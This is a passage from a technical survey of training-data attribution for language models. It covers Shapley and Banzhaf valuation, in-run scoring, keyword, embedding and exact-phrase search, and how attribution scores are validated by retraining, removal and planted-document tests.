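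In the example, suppose the valuer decides that a model trained on a single source is too poor to use, and sets its value to 0. The larger collections keep their values and the finished model is the same, but the scores change from 3, 3 and 4 to about 2.67, 2.67 and 4.67. Both choices are defensible, and C's owner would gain from the second. Diehl and Wilson also describe ways for a dishonest valuer to search, with little computation, for a choice that favours a particular contributor. Tamine, Vono and Heymann (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, propose a measure of how far the scores shift when the value function changes, which valuers can report.

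A harmful document can also earn positive credit. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, describe a poisoned document that happens to reduce the loss. Because Shapley values are linear, a document's total credit is the sum of its credit on each test prompt. If a document earns 0.01 on each of a thousand prompts and loses 2 on one dangerous prompt, its total credit is 8. This value function gives the dangerous prompt too little weight, and a safety team would do better to score documents on the harmful behaviour alone. Zahn and colleagues instead weight documents by outside evidence, such as the contributor's track record and whether anyone has verified the data. They acknowledge that these weights no longer measure what a document adds to the model.

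### Copying and splitting

Because duplicates get equal shares, contributors have a reason to make more of them. If the owner of A submits a second copy, three interchangeable documents each get 2. The owner of A now collects 4 instead of 3, and the owner of B drops from 3 to 2, although the model has learned nothing new.

The effect of splitting a document depends on how its parts work together. If each half of A is worth 3 alone and B duplicates both halves, A's owner still gets 3 in total. If the halves are useless apart, B adds the full 6 unless both halves arrive before it, which happens in a third of the orders. B's owner then gets 4 and A's owner gets 2. Payment can therefore depend on how the text is divided into documents.

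One remedy is to treat everything a contributor owns as a single player. The second copy of A then adds nothing to its owner's credit, and the two owners get 3 each again. This works only if the valuer knows who owns what, and a contributor could still get around it by registering under two names.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, instead use Asymmetric Data Shapley, which includes only orders in which original data arrive before anything derived from them, such as paraphrases or synthetic examples. If records show that B was copied from A, A gets the full 6 and B gets 0. In their experiments, averaging over all orders moved value from useful originals to redundant derived data. Their method gives up symmetry between originals and copies, and it needs records of which came first. These are often missing for text scraped from the web.

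### Training fewer models

An exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the data. Three sources have 8 subsets, 20 have about a million, and 50 have about $10^{15}$. This is infeasible for a corpus of a billion documents, so every practical method either estimates the average contribution or changes the underlying cooperative game, meaning what counts as a player or how each subset is scored.

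Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders of the documents. For each order, they add the documents one by one, retrain after each addition, and record the change in performance. They stop once performance is close to that of the full model, and record zero for the remaining documents in that order. Each document's average over many orders approaches its Shapley value, apart from the small contributions that stopping early leaves out. Each order still takes many training runs, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

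Scoring whole sources reduces the number of players. Ghorbani and Zou valued the patient records of 22 British health centres by how much they helped predict colon cancer. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. Across the whole dataset, older people were more likely to be diagnosed, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients hardly differed. They suspect that this mismatch explains the score. If so, accurate records from an unusual population can have negative value. A single score for the whole centre would also hide any individual records that helped.

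Sun and colleagues score each document individually but use groups to simplify the calculation. To score a document, they treat the others in its group as separate players and every other group as one player. With 10,000 documents in 100 equal groups, this leaves 199 players. The scores are approximate because the calculation leaves out subsets that contain only part of another group. Even 199 players have far too many subsets to try, so they also train a second network on a sample of subsets to predict the scores for new outputs. They tested the method on image classifiers.

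In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) group language data by source and use 64 random orders. They retrain a very simple text classifier instead of the language model, assuming that both would rank the sources alike. They acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed, and that anyone using the scores for a particular language model would have to check it.

Retraining also introduces noise, since two runs on the same data produce different models. Wang and Jia estimated the values of 20 small photographs five times, changing only the random seed for training. The rank correlation between runs averaged 0.04 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out. The Shapley value is sensitive to this noise partly because it gives every size of collection the same total weight. Only one collection contains all the other documents and only one contains none, so noise in the few models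 trained on the largest and smallest collections counts heavily.

Data Banzhaf, an alternative to data Shapley, gives every collection of the other documents the same weight, as if a coin toss decided whether to include each one. Of all semivalues, it provably tolerates the most noise before two clearly different documents can swap ranks. It also makes better use of each trained model, because every model contributes to every document's score. However, it gives up the efficiency property, so the scores need not add up to the total value of the training set.

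That drawback doesn't show up in the original example, where the Banzhaf values are also 3, 3 and 4. But with the second copy of A, each of the three duplicates gets only 1.5, and the scores add up to 8.5 instead of 10. With a thousand duplicates, each one adds something only if the coin tosses exclude the other 999, so all of them score practically zero. Data Banzhaf therefore has the same problem with heavily copied text that data Shapley was meant to solve.

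### Scores in a corpus with many contributors

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, work out what happens to one contributor's Shapley value as more and more others join. If there are $I$ contributors in all, the value of contributor $i$ is approximately

$$\phi_i \approx \frac{n_i}{\bar n}\, c_i\, \frac{\ln I}{I}.$$

Here $n_i$ is the size of the contributor's dataset, $\bar n$ is the average size, and $c_i$ measures how the data differ from everyone else's in ways that affect the value. The logarithm comes from averaging over the orders in which contributors can arrive. A contributor who arrives after $k$ others adds a fraction of about $n_i/(k\bar n)$ to the pool and shifts the value by that fraction of $c_i$. Averaging $1/k$ over every possible position gives roughly $(\ln I)/I$.

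Going from a thousand contributors to a million would cut a contributor's value by a factor of 500. A contributor whose data closely resemble the average has a $c_i$ near zero, which leaves only a smaller remainder of order $1/I$. Such small values fit the aim of sharing credit among overlapping sources, but they are hard to estimate. Tamine and colleagues' guarantee requires many more than $I^2/(\ln I)^2$ random orders, which is about 21,000 for a thousand contributors and 5 billion for a million. That is a worst-case requirement, and the error fell faster in their simulation.

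The formula also implies that about half of the leading term comes from positions in the ordering where at most $\sqrt{I}$ other contributors come before. With a million contributors, about half of that term would depend on models trained on data from a thousand or fewer. Diehl and Wilson's objection about tiny training sets is therefore most serious for large corpora, because much of a contributor's score would come from models trained on so little data that nobody would build them.

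The analysis assumes that contributors are drawn independently from one population, but web authors who copy each other are not independent. It also assumes that value depends smoothly on the mix of data and not on the amount, although language models generally improve with more data. The formula is therefore best used as a guide to how fast scores shrink, not to calculate anyone's share.

### Scoring documents during one training run

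*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduces In-Run Data Shapley, which avoids retraining by treating each training step as a separate game. The players are the documents in that step's batch. The value of a subset is how much the loss on the query would fall if only those documents contributed to the update. Because the Shapley value is linear, a document's scores can be added up over all the steps.

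Its simplest version approximates the fall in loss by a straight line. Using the learning rate $\eta$ and the gradients from the last section, a document's score for one step is $\eta\,\nabla f^\top \nabla L(z)$. This is TracIn's formula, applied at every step instead of at a few checkpoints. Each document's contribution is independent of the rest of the batch, so there is no overlap to share. A second version subtracts a correction for curvature:

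$$\phi_z \approx \eta\,\nabla f^\top \nabla L(z) \;-\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla L(z)^\top H_f \sum_{j \in \text{batch}} \nabla L(z_j),$$

where $H_f$ is the Hessian of the loss on the query. Suppose one copy of a document would lower that loss by $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, where the 0.1 is the effect of curvature. Two copies in the same batch double the first term but quadruple the second, so together they lower the loss by 1.6. The simple version gives each copy 1, and the corrected version gives each 0.8.

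However, copies usually fall into different batches, where the correction has no effect. If the model learns most of a fact from the first copy, the gradient on later copies shrinks, and so do their scores. In the extreme case, the model learns everything from A before B appears, so A gets 6 and B gets 0. In-Run Data Shapley's scores thus depend on the order used in training, whereas the original Shapley value averages over all orders. In-Run Data Shapley also takes the model at the start of each step as given, so it doesn't show what a model trained without the document from the beginning would have learned.

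Wang and colleagues' version of data Shapley scores documents by their effect on the particular model that the developer trained, using quantities that training produces anyway. On GPT-2 small, the simple version took barely longer than ordinary training, and the corrected one took about twice as long. The developer has to choose the queries before training begins, or save checkpoints and use them to make a rougher estimate afterwards.

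In another test, GPT-4 wrote new texts on topics similar to those of passages in the training data, but in different words. Among about 320,000 training passages, data Shapley ranked the original 142nd on average with the correction and 146th without it, so the correction made very little difference here. Influence functions ranked the original 292nd on average, and BM25 ranked it 20,917th. In a separate test, about 16% of the training passages had negative scores, and retraining without them reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. This is direct evidence that the scores can identify a group of unhelpful documents, but not that they divide credit fairly among helpful ones.

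These formulas assume plain SGD. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based. This version treats the running averages from earlier steps as fixed. Within a single Adam run, its scores correlated above 0.99 with the actual effects of one-step updates, compared with 0.84 for the SGD formula. It slowed the training of GPT-2 small by about 5%.

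They go further and argue that a document's value depends fundamentally on the optimizer, because scores from separate SGD and Adam runs had a correlation of only 0.11. When they estimated Shapley values by retraining, the rank correlation between the two optimizers was about 0.05. But Wang and Jia found a similarly low correlation between reruns with the *same* optimizer, though on a different task, so much of the disagreement may be training noise. The comparison within a single run is better evidence that the formula should match the optimizer.

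## What can be learned by searching the training text for similar passages?

A search for similar passages needs only the training text and the model's output, whereas influence functions and data Shapley need access to the model, either to compute its gradients or to retrain it. The search also takes far less compute, and anyone can look at a result and see why it matched.

### Matching rare words

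BM25, the keyword formula that came up earlier as a rival to TrackStar, scores a passage by the words it shares with the search text and gives rare words more weight. In a common form, the score of passage $d$ for search text $q$ is

$$\sum_{w \in q} \ln\frac{N}{n_w}\cdot\frac{(k+1)\,t_{w,d}}{t_{w,d}+k\,(1-b+b\,\ell_d)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of passages, $n_w$ is how many of them contain the word $w$, $t_{w,d}$ is how often $w$ occurs in passage $d$, and $\ell_d$ is the length of $d$ relative to the average. The constants $k$ and $b$ are often 1.2 and 0.75. The second factor keeps a passage from ranking highly just because it repeats a word or is long.

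Take a million passages of equal length. "Warsaw" occurs in 1,000 of them, "Poland" in 2,000 and "capital" in 20,000, so the three words have weights of 6.9, 6.2 and 3.9. Words like "the" occur nearly everywhere and have almost no weight. A search for "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" then gives these scores:

| Passage | BM25 score |
|---|---|
| "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" | 17.0 |
| "In the Middle Ages the capital of Poland was Kraków, not Warsaw" | 17.0 |
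| Railway times that mention Warsaw ten times | 13.6 |
| "The capital of Peru is Lima" | 3.9 |

The second passage scores as high as the first because BM25 ignores word order and negation. In a real example from *FASTTRACK* (2024), the claim was that a company's websites reached more than 100 million visitors a month, and the second result gave the figure as 95 million. BM25 also did much worse when the wording changed.

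The search is fast because the software keeps, for each word, a list of the passages that contain it. It can go straight to the passages that mention Warsaw.

### Comparing embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embedding search ranks passages by the angle between their lists and the query's. It can find "Poland is governed from Warsaw" even though that sentence shares few words with the query. It would probably also return the sentence about Peru, since it is also about a capital.

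The network can be the model under study or a separate one built for search. Either way, it processes each passage once, and later queries reuse the stored embeddings. Chang and colleagues used a search model called Gecko, which describes a passage in 768 numbers. Their gradient method, TrackStar, needed 65,536 numbers per passage, and its index of 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes. At the same precision, Gecko's embeddings of the same passages would take up about one terabyte.

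### Finding exact phrases in trillions of words

OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, looks for phrases in a model's reply that occur word for word in the model's training data. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the open model OLMo 2 32B, including the midtraining and post-training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

The tool relies on a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. All the positions where "Warsaw is the capital" begins are therefore next to each other. Each comparison halves the part of the list still to be searched, so about 40 comparisons are enough to find a phrase among trillions of tokens.

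OLMoTrace works in five steps:

1. Starting from each token of the reply, it finds the longest phrase that also occurs in the training data. It drops phrases that lie inside longer matches, and phrases that break off mid-word or run past the end of a sentence.
2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the words in each phrase and keeps the phrases with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual. A reply of 458 tokens keeps 23 phrases.
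3. It retrieves up to ten training passages for each phrase, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping phrases, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the whole reply as the search text.

For replies of that length, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average on a machine without a graphics processor. The main requirement is disk space. According to *Infini-gram* (2024), which describes the underlying search engine, the index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for this corpus. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) shrinks the index to 44% of the size of the text by storing only part of the sorted list and reconstructing the rest when needed.

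Exact matching works less well when words have been changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method, because the new names split the matching text into short phrases that many programs share.

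*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) allows for substituted, added and missing words, and can search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. It builds up the phrase word by word and drops any variant that doesn't occur in the corpus, which keeps the number of variants manageable. But looser matching also lets in phrases with different meanings. For example, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62 on its similarity scale, where identical phrases score 1.

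### Pages an assistant looks up

Many assistants now search the web while answering and link to the pages they used. Wührl and colleagues distinguish these pages, which are part of the model's input, from training data, which determines its parameters. A linked page may be only an hour old, too recent to have contributed to training.

In *Attribution in the Age of AI*, Hardinges and Bejan (2026) explain how Anthropic's assistant Claude adds such links. The system divides the retrieved pages into numbered chunks, and Claude cites the numbers of the chunks that support its claims. Crediting sources this way is much easier than tracing training data, but Hardinges and Bejan cite a study in which over 30% of replies from leading search-enabled models named no source.

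A link shows that a page supports the answer, but the model might have given the same answer without it. If an assistant looks up the capital of Poland and cites a travel site, it could probably have answered from its training alone. OLMoTrace starts only after the reply is finished, so the documents it finds could have influenced the reply only through training.

### Keyword search against gradients

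Researchers have repeatedly tested which methods are best at finding the training documents that state a fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) ran the first such test in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned the model mT5 on sentences with a name blanked out, and chose facts that it got wrong before this training and right afterwards. They then tested how well each method found the sentences that stated each fact.

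The measure was *mean reciprocal rank*, which gives 1 point if the first correct sentence is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. BM25 averaged 0.78. The best alternative, which combined embeddings from the model with the gradient method TracIn, averaged 0.68. BM25 scored higher even though it had no access to the model and the other methods only had to rank a small set of candidates that included all the right answers.

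The result reversed when Akyürek and colleagues invented facts and varied the wording, for example by writing the same name as "entity-4" in one place and "IV-entity" in another. Of TracIn's top ten sentences, 99.5% stated the fact, compared with 52% of BM25's. TracIn again had the easier task of ranking a small set. But BM25 clearly did better in the first test partly because nearly all real sentences about Warsaw contain the word "Warsaw".

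Keyword search has kept its lead on real facts. *DATE-LM* (2025) hid ten supporting examples for each fact among several thousand others. For a model with a billion parameters, BM25 had 78% of them in its top 50, while the best gradient method had 23%. Chang and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia comparison on the 365 million passages of their model's actual pretraining data, using another model to judge whether a passage stated the fact:

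| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability after one training step on a top-ten passage |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko embeddings | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Part of BM25's lead may come from fixable flaws in the gradient methods. Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function that always returns the same value, and varied one feature of the training data at a time. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name. TRAK, a gradient method, found about 90% of the relevant documents when there was one per fact, but under 10% when there were 50.

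In one study, only a few tokens in each document carried the relevant information, and averaging over the whole document obscured them. The usual loss also gives almost no gradient for tokens that the model already predicts confidently, which may be the ones that state the fact. Correcting the loss for this and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of the right documents found by a plain gradient comparison from 1% to 100% in one test.

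Earlier comparisons gave conflicting results on whether BM25 or gradients work better, but they used different data, queries and tasks, so nobody could tell why. Wording seems to explain much of the disagreement. In the retraining study by Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, BM25 was perfect at finding sentences with reflexive pronouns but worse than the best influence method at finding facts.

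### Why a matching passage may not be a cause

BM25 ranks passages without using the model, so the order is the same whether the model learned from them, was unaffected by them or was never trained on them. Ranking by embeddings from a separate search model has the same limitation. Neither method can show which of a thousand statements about Warsaw affected the model's answer, or whether the answer would have been the same without any of them.

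The table shows the same pattern as the earlier Wikipedia comparison. TrackStar's passages stated the fact less often than BM25's but raised the probability of the right answer more than twice as much, again on a measure that somewhat favours TrackStar.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, which studies how small models learn 15 points of English grammar from Wikipedia. For each point, they set aside the sentences that directly show the construction. From the rest, they removed either the 60,000 with the highest influence scores, the 60,000 most similar to the test sentences by BM25, or a random 60,000 of matching length and word frequency, and then retrained the model.

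Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 12 percentage points more than removing the random ones. It also lowered accuracy more than removing the sentences BM25 chose. The influential sentences were only slightly more similar in wording to the test sentences than the random ones were. Many instead shared part of the test sentences' grammatical structure, which a keyword search cannot detect. In some experiments, models learned a behaviour from text with no visible connection to it.

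Liu and colleagues warn against treating OLMoTrace's results as causes of what the model wrote, or even as evidence for it. In one of their examples, OLMo wrote "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story, and OLMoTrace found the phrase in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model may have learned the phrase there, but it could also have learned it from other texts or put it together from common words.

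Longer and more unusual matches are less likely to be coincidences. If a model reproduces two hundred words of a novel, it almost certainly trained on the novel or on something that quotes it, but the search can't show which copy influenced the output. An exact search of the full training data can also prove that a sentence does not occur there word for word, which gradient methods that score only a sample of the data cannot do.

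### How far the methods agree

Keyword search takes less compute than gradient methods and could replace them if the two ranked documents mostly alike. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, checked whether 12 methods rank documents alike: four based on gradients, three on the trained model's internal states, two on embeddings from separate models, and three on word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five tasks: general instructions, maths, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random documents.

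Agreement between two methods was measured in three ways: whether they treated the same documents as similar to each other, how strongly their full rankings correlated, and how often one method's scores correctly predicted which of two documents the other would rank higher. On the third measure, guessing would be right half the time.

Methods from the same family generally agreed on which documents were alike, and the gradient methods and the embedding methods predicted each other's selections well. But only the two embedding methods ranked the whole set similarly. Even the rankings from gradient methods with and without the Hessian had almost no correlation.

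Agreement between families was low on all three measures. Predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only within a family. Across families, only word overlap and embeddings predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy. The correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible.

According to the paper's summary, agreement across families depends on the task, but according to its detailed results, the accuracy of these predictions is largely the same from task to task. The clearest variation was within the gradient family, where accuracy for one pair of methods was 56% on general instructions, 11 to 20 points lower than on the other tasks. Schoenegger and Roth also found differences between tasks when they inspected examples by hand. The methods tended to agree on documents with a similar layout in maths and code, and on documents with a similar type of question in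 reading comprehension and fact tracing.

The study did not test which methods were right. Its results may not apply exactly to an ordinary keyword search, because its version of BM25 counts two documents as similar if they match the same other documents. Still, agreement this low makes it risky to substitute a method from one family for one from another.

The choice of method also leaves room for abuse. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, even after others had failed to support it. In a dispute over whose text taught a model that Warsaw is Poland's capital, an encyclopedia publisher would benefit from insisting on BM25, since its pages state the fact. A publisher of quiz books might prefer a gradient-based method, which can also credit text that teaches a model how to answer questions about capitals. The parties could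 prevent this by agreeing on a method before anyone sees the scores.

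## How well do attribution scores predict what retraining shows?

Attribution methods often rank the same documents very differently. Researchers can test directly which ranking is right by retraining the model on different data and seeing what changes. Doing this for every document would take too much compute, so they check the scores on a sample of removals or additions. Their choice of sample affects what they can learn.

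### Removing one document at a time

The most direct check is to measure the leave-one-out effect. Researchers retrain the model without one document, repeat this for some other documents, and compare the measured effects with the influence scores. They usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores put the documents in the right order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if the scores reverse the order.

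*LoRIF*, the study that took 2,550 training runs, chose its 50 documents at random before computing any scores. The result therefore applies to ordinary documents, not just to those a method ranks highly. In each repetition, all 51 models had the same starting parameters and saw the data in the same order. Removing a document left its batch with seven documents instead of eight and did not move any others.

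Such careful matching is necessary because random variation between training runs can easily hide the effect of one document. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) inserts a 194-token passage into one batch early in pretraining and keeps everything else bit-for-bit identical. This moved the parameters 44% as far as changing the random seed does (the seed determines such things as the starting parameters and the order of the data). But most of that distance made little difference to the model. Along a straight line between the parameters trained with and without the passage, the loss rose only 3% as much as it does between models with different seeds.

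The test also works badly for documents that repeat each other. The thousand statements about Warsaw all have effects near zero, so their measured order is mostly chance, and even a perfect method would seem to fail. Yu and colleagues warn that, because of this noise, a method that agrees better with leave-one-out results isn't necessarily better at finding relevant documents.

### The linear datamodeling score

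Removing many documents at once has larger effects, which are easier to measure. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK, uses random subsets of the training data, often half of it. Researchers train a model on each subset and measure the query. To predict the result, they add up the influence scores of the documents in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and results, averaged over queries:

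$$\text{LDS} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \rho\left(\Big[\sum_{z \in S_j} s_q(z)\Big]_{j=1}^{M},\; \big[F_q(S_j)\big]_{j=1}^{M}\right).$$

Here $Q$ is the number of queries, $S_1$ to $S_M$ are the subsets, $s_q(z)$ is the influence score of document $z$, $F_q(S_j)$ is the average result of training on $S_j$, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation.

Suppose there are only four documents. A method estimates that A lowers the loss on "Warsaw" by 0.5, B by 0.3, C by 0.1 and D not at all. There are six ways to train on half of the documents:

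| Training documents | Predicted fall in loss | Rank | Fall after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.55 | 2 |
| A, C | 0.6 | 2 | 0.60 | 1 |
| A, D | 0.5 | 3 | 0.50 | 4 |
| B, C | 0.4 | 4 | 0.52 | 3 |
| B, D | 0.3 | 5 | 0.40 | 5 |
| C, D | 0.1 | 6 | 0.10 | 6 |

The rank correlation is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (M^3 - M)$, where $d$ is the difference between a subset's two ranks. The two ranks differ by one for four subsets, so the LDS is $1 - 24/210 = 0.89$.

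The method clearly overestimated the value of having both A and B, as would happen if they partly repeated each other, but this barely lowered its score. The score would have been the same if every estimate had been ten times too large. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that sums of individual scores can lose the joint effects of documents, and that a rank correlation doesn't measure whether predicted changes have the right size.

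*MathaMAGICal* (2026) has a real example of the problem with size. It checks attribution scores during four stretches of training in which a model learns mathematics, using 48 removals in each. The median correlation was 0.99 in three stretches and 0.86 in the one where the model began getting answers right. The retraining effects were 44 times smaller in the last stretch than in the first, a difference the correlations don't measure.

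Common properties are also hard to test with random subsets. If a thousand documents name Poland's capital, a random half of the data will contain about 500 of them, and the model will learn the fact every time. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), which traces concepts in image generators, rejects the LDS for this reason. Removing half of a collection of portraits still leaves plenty of people with glasses. Removal might affect the model only once few examples are left, and a test that always keeps half of the data would miss this.

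### How chance limits the score

Even perfect attribution can get a low LDS, because the result of training on a subset also depends on the seed. If the seed swapped the results for "A, C" and "B, D" in the example, the LDS would drop from 0.89 to 0.20, although the influence scores would be as good as before.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate how much the score suffers. Let $\lambda$ be the variance in results due to the seed, divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. If researchers average $R$ training runs for each subset, then

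$$\text{observed correlation} = \frac{\text{correlation without noise}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

A perfect method has a correlation of 1 without noise, so the highest score it can expect is $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. The ratios below are the ones Vary and colleagues measured, and the ceilings follow from the formula:

| Model and task | Noise ratio $\lambda$ | Ceiling with one run per subset | Ceiling with five |
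|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier, ten kinds of object | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, deciding whether a sentence answers a question | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The ceilings are approximate because the noise varies between queries and the formula is for ordinary correlation, which is usually slightly higher than rank correlation. Even so, a score of 0.45 would be close to the ceiling for the image classifier with one run per subset, but mediocre for GPT-2.

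More runs raise the highest score a method can reach, but they take more compute. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), which introduced SOURCE, notes that the number of training runs is the number of subsets multiplied by the number of seeds. Vary and colleagues suggest that two runs per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct the score for it. They could then estimate the usual five-run score equally well with a fifth to a half as many runs. They also correct a smaller bias that comes from using few subsets. With that correction, 32 subsets worked as well as 96 without it.

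Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove the noise by fixing the seed and the order of the data, so that only the missing documents can change the outcome. Their method therefore predicts how one particular model would have turned out, not how models trained on such data turn out on average. Someone investigating an existing model might well want that prediction. A developer planning to retrain on cleaner data needs the average, and averaging the predictions over many seeds would provide it.

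MAGIC is very accurate at the task it was designed for. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and removed a random 1% of the fine-tuning data at a time. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy declined when they removed as much as 20%, because even an exact derivative predicts well only for small changes.

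Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a software library for attribution, compared four methods on GPT-2, using 50 queries and 400 retrained models. The model was again a fine-tuned one:

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 |

But Vary and colleagues got an LDS of 0.46 for EK-FAC when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on similar text. They averaged its scores over ten trained models and the retraining results over five runs per subset. An LDS is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test, and comparing scores from different papers can be misleading.

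LDS scores for pretraining are much lower. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) propose STRIDE, which learns small adjustments to a model's internal activations, each imitating the effect of training on one subset of the data. It then searches for a small number of documents that would explain those effects. They tested it on models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, using 256 subsets of the pretraining data. STRIDE's LDS was between 0.16 and 0.18 at every size, the best of the methods they compared.

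For the largest model, STRIDE scored 0.17, an embedding search 0.13, the gradient method LoGra 0.11 and a keyword search 0.09. A rank correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ranks. Seed noise may partly explain the low score, but STRIDE also has an advantage in this test because it is trained to make the effects of documents additive, and the LDS is based on the same assumption.

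AirRep ranks documents by embeddings learned for attribution. In fine-tuning tests, STRIDE did better than AirRep on two datasets and worse on two others. The highest score in the comparison was AirRep's 0.46 on a dataset of safe and unsafe replies, but that test used only five subsets.

### Removing the documents at the top

A developer who finds a problem would remove the documents with the highest attribution scores for it, rather than a random half of the data. In removal tests, which imitate this, researchers delete the highest-ranked documents, retrain the model, and compare the result with that of deleting the same amount of random text. In a variant that *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) calls the brittleness test, they count how many top-ranked examples they must remove before the model's prediction flips.

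Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text related to dangerous biology, a subject its developers had filtered out of its pretraining data, and used MAGIC to score every token. Removing the top-scoring 10% of tokens and retraining raised the loss on a biology test by 0.062, about 21 times the rise of 0.003 from removing a random 10%. But a rise of 0.062 lowers the probability of the right answer by only about 6%.

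Berdoz and colleagues took four texts that their small model had written in the style of various books, and removed the 20, 50 or 100 training passages that their method ranked highest for those texts. Retraining without these passages raised the loss on the four texts more than retraining without the passages chosen by BM25, TrackStar or an embedding search. This agrees with their results from the tail-patch step, which takes much less compute, but four texts are too few to establish that the tail-patch step is reliable in general.

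A successful removal test shows that the top-ranked documents matter as a group, but reveals little about their order or about lower-ranked documents. It also doesn't show that the top-ranked documents matter specifically for the query. In Yu and colleagues' removal test, for example, accuracy also fell on other facts of the same type. A ranking can still be right if its removal test fails, because the remaining documents may teach the model the same thing.

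### Planting documents

In another kind of test, researchers add documents to the training data and check whether a method finds them. *Precision at k* is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked documents that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of all relevant documents that appear in those $k$. If there are 20 planted documents and 5 of them are in the top ten, precision at 10 is 50% and recall is 25%. This test doesn't require retraining on subsets, so it works for larger models, but it measures how well a method finds relevant documents rather than how well it finds the documents that changed the model.

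The choice of planted text strongly affects the result. In *DATE-LM*'s ordinary test on facts, BM25 found far more of the supporting examples than any gradient method. Another version of the test replaces names in the supporting examples with similar but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so the model learns a false fact and shared words are a much weaker clue. In this version, with a billion-parameter model, BM25's recall in the top 50 fell to 31%, while the best gradient method reached 50%.

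With an 8-billion-parameter model, the best gradient method and a simple comparison of the model's internal states on the two texts both reached 63%. The better results don't seem to depend on gradients.

A planted document may also have had no effect on the model. Dagli and colleagues planted copies of problems from a maths benchmark in the training data of a half-billion-parameter model, which then solved 82% to 90% of those problems. LoGra placed 62% of the copies at the extremes of its rankings, where chance would put about 1%. Adding STRIDE's rankings raised this to 74%, although adding a second list cannot lower the figure. AirRep found more copies than either method. However, it was recognising identical text whether or not the model had learned from it, as it found 94% of the copies of problems the model had not memorised and 90% of those it had.

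### Training with and without the evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues combined retraining with this kind of search in a controlled study in November 2026. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They sorted the training sentences into those with the property and those without it.
2. They trained one model on everything and another only on the sentences without the property. They kept the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong.
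3. They ranked a sample of about 5 million sentences by influence on each of these queries, and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

The second step is important because it tests whether the model needed the deleted sentences. Earlier studies of pretraining had mostly assumed that models learned a fact from the text that stated it.

For grammar, they used English text from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed works, and trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For facts, they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They compared K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity. The table gives the results for the models trained on the most text:

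| Property | Example | Best precision at 10 from influence methods | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | "There are few cars" | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | 100% |
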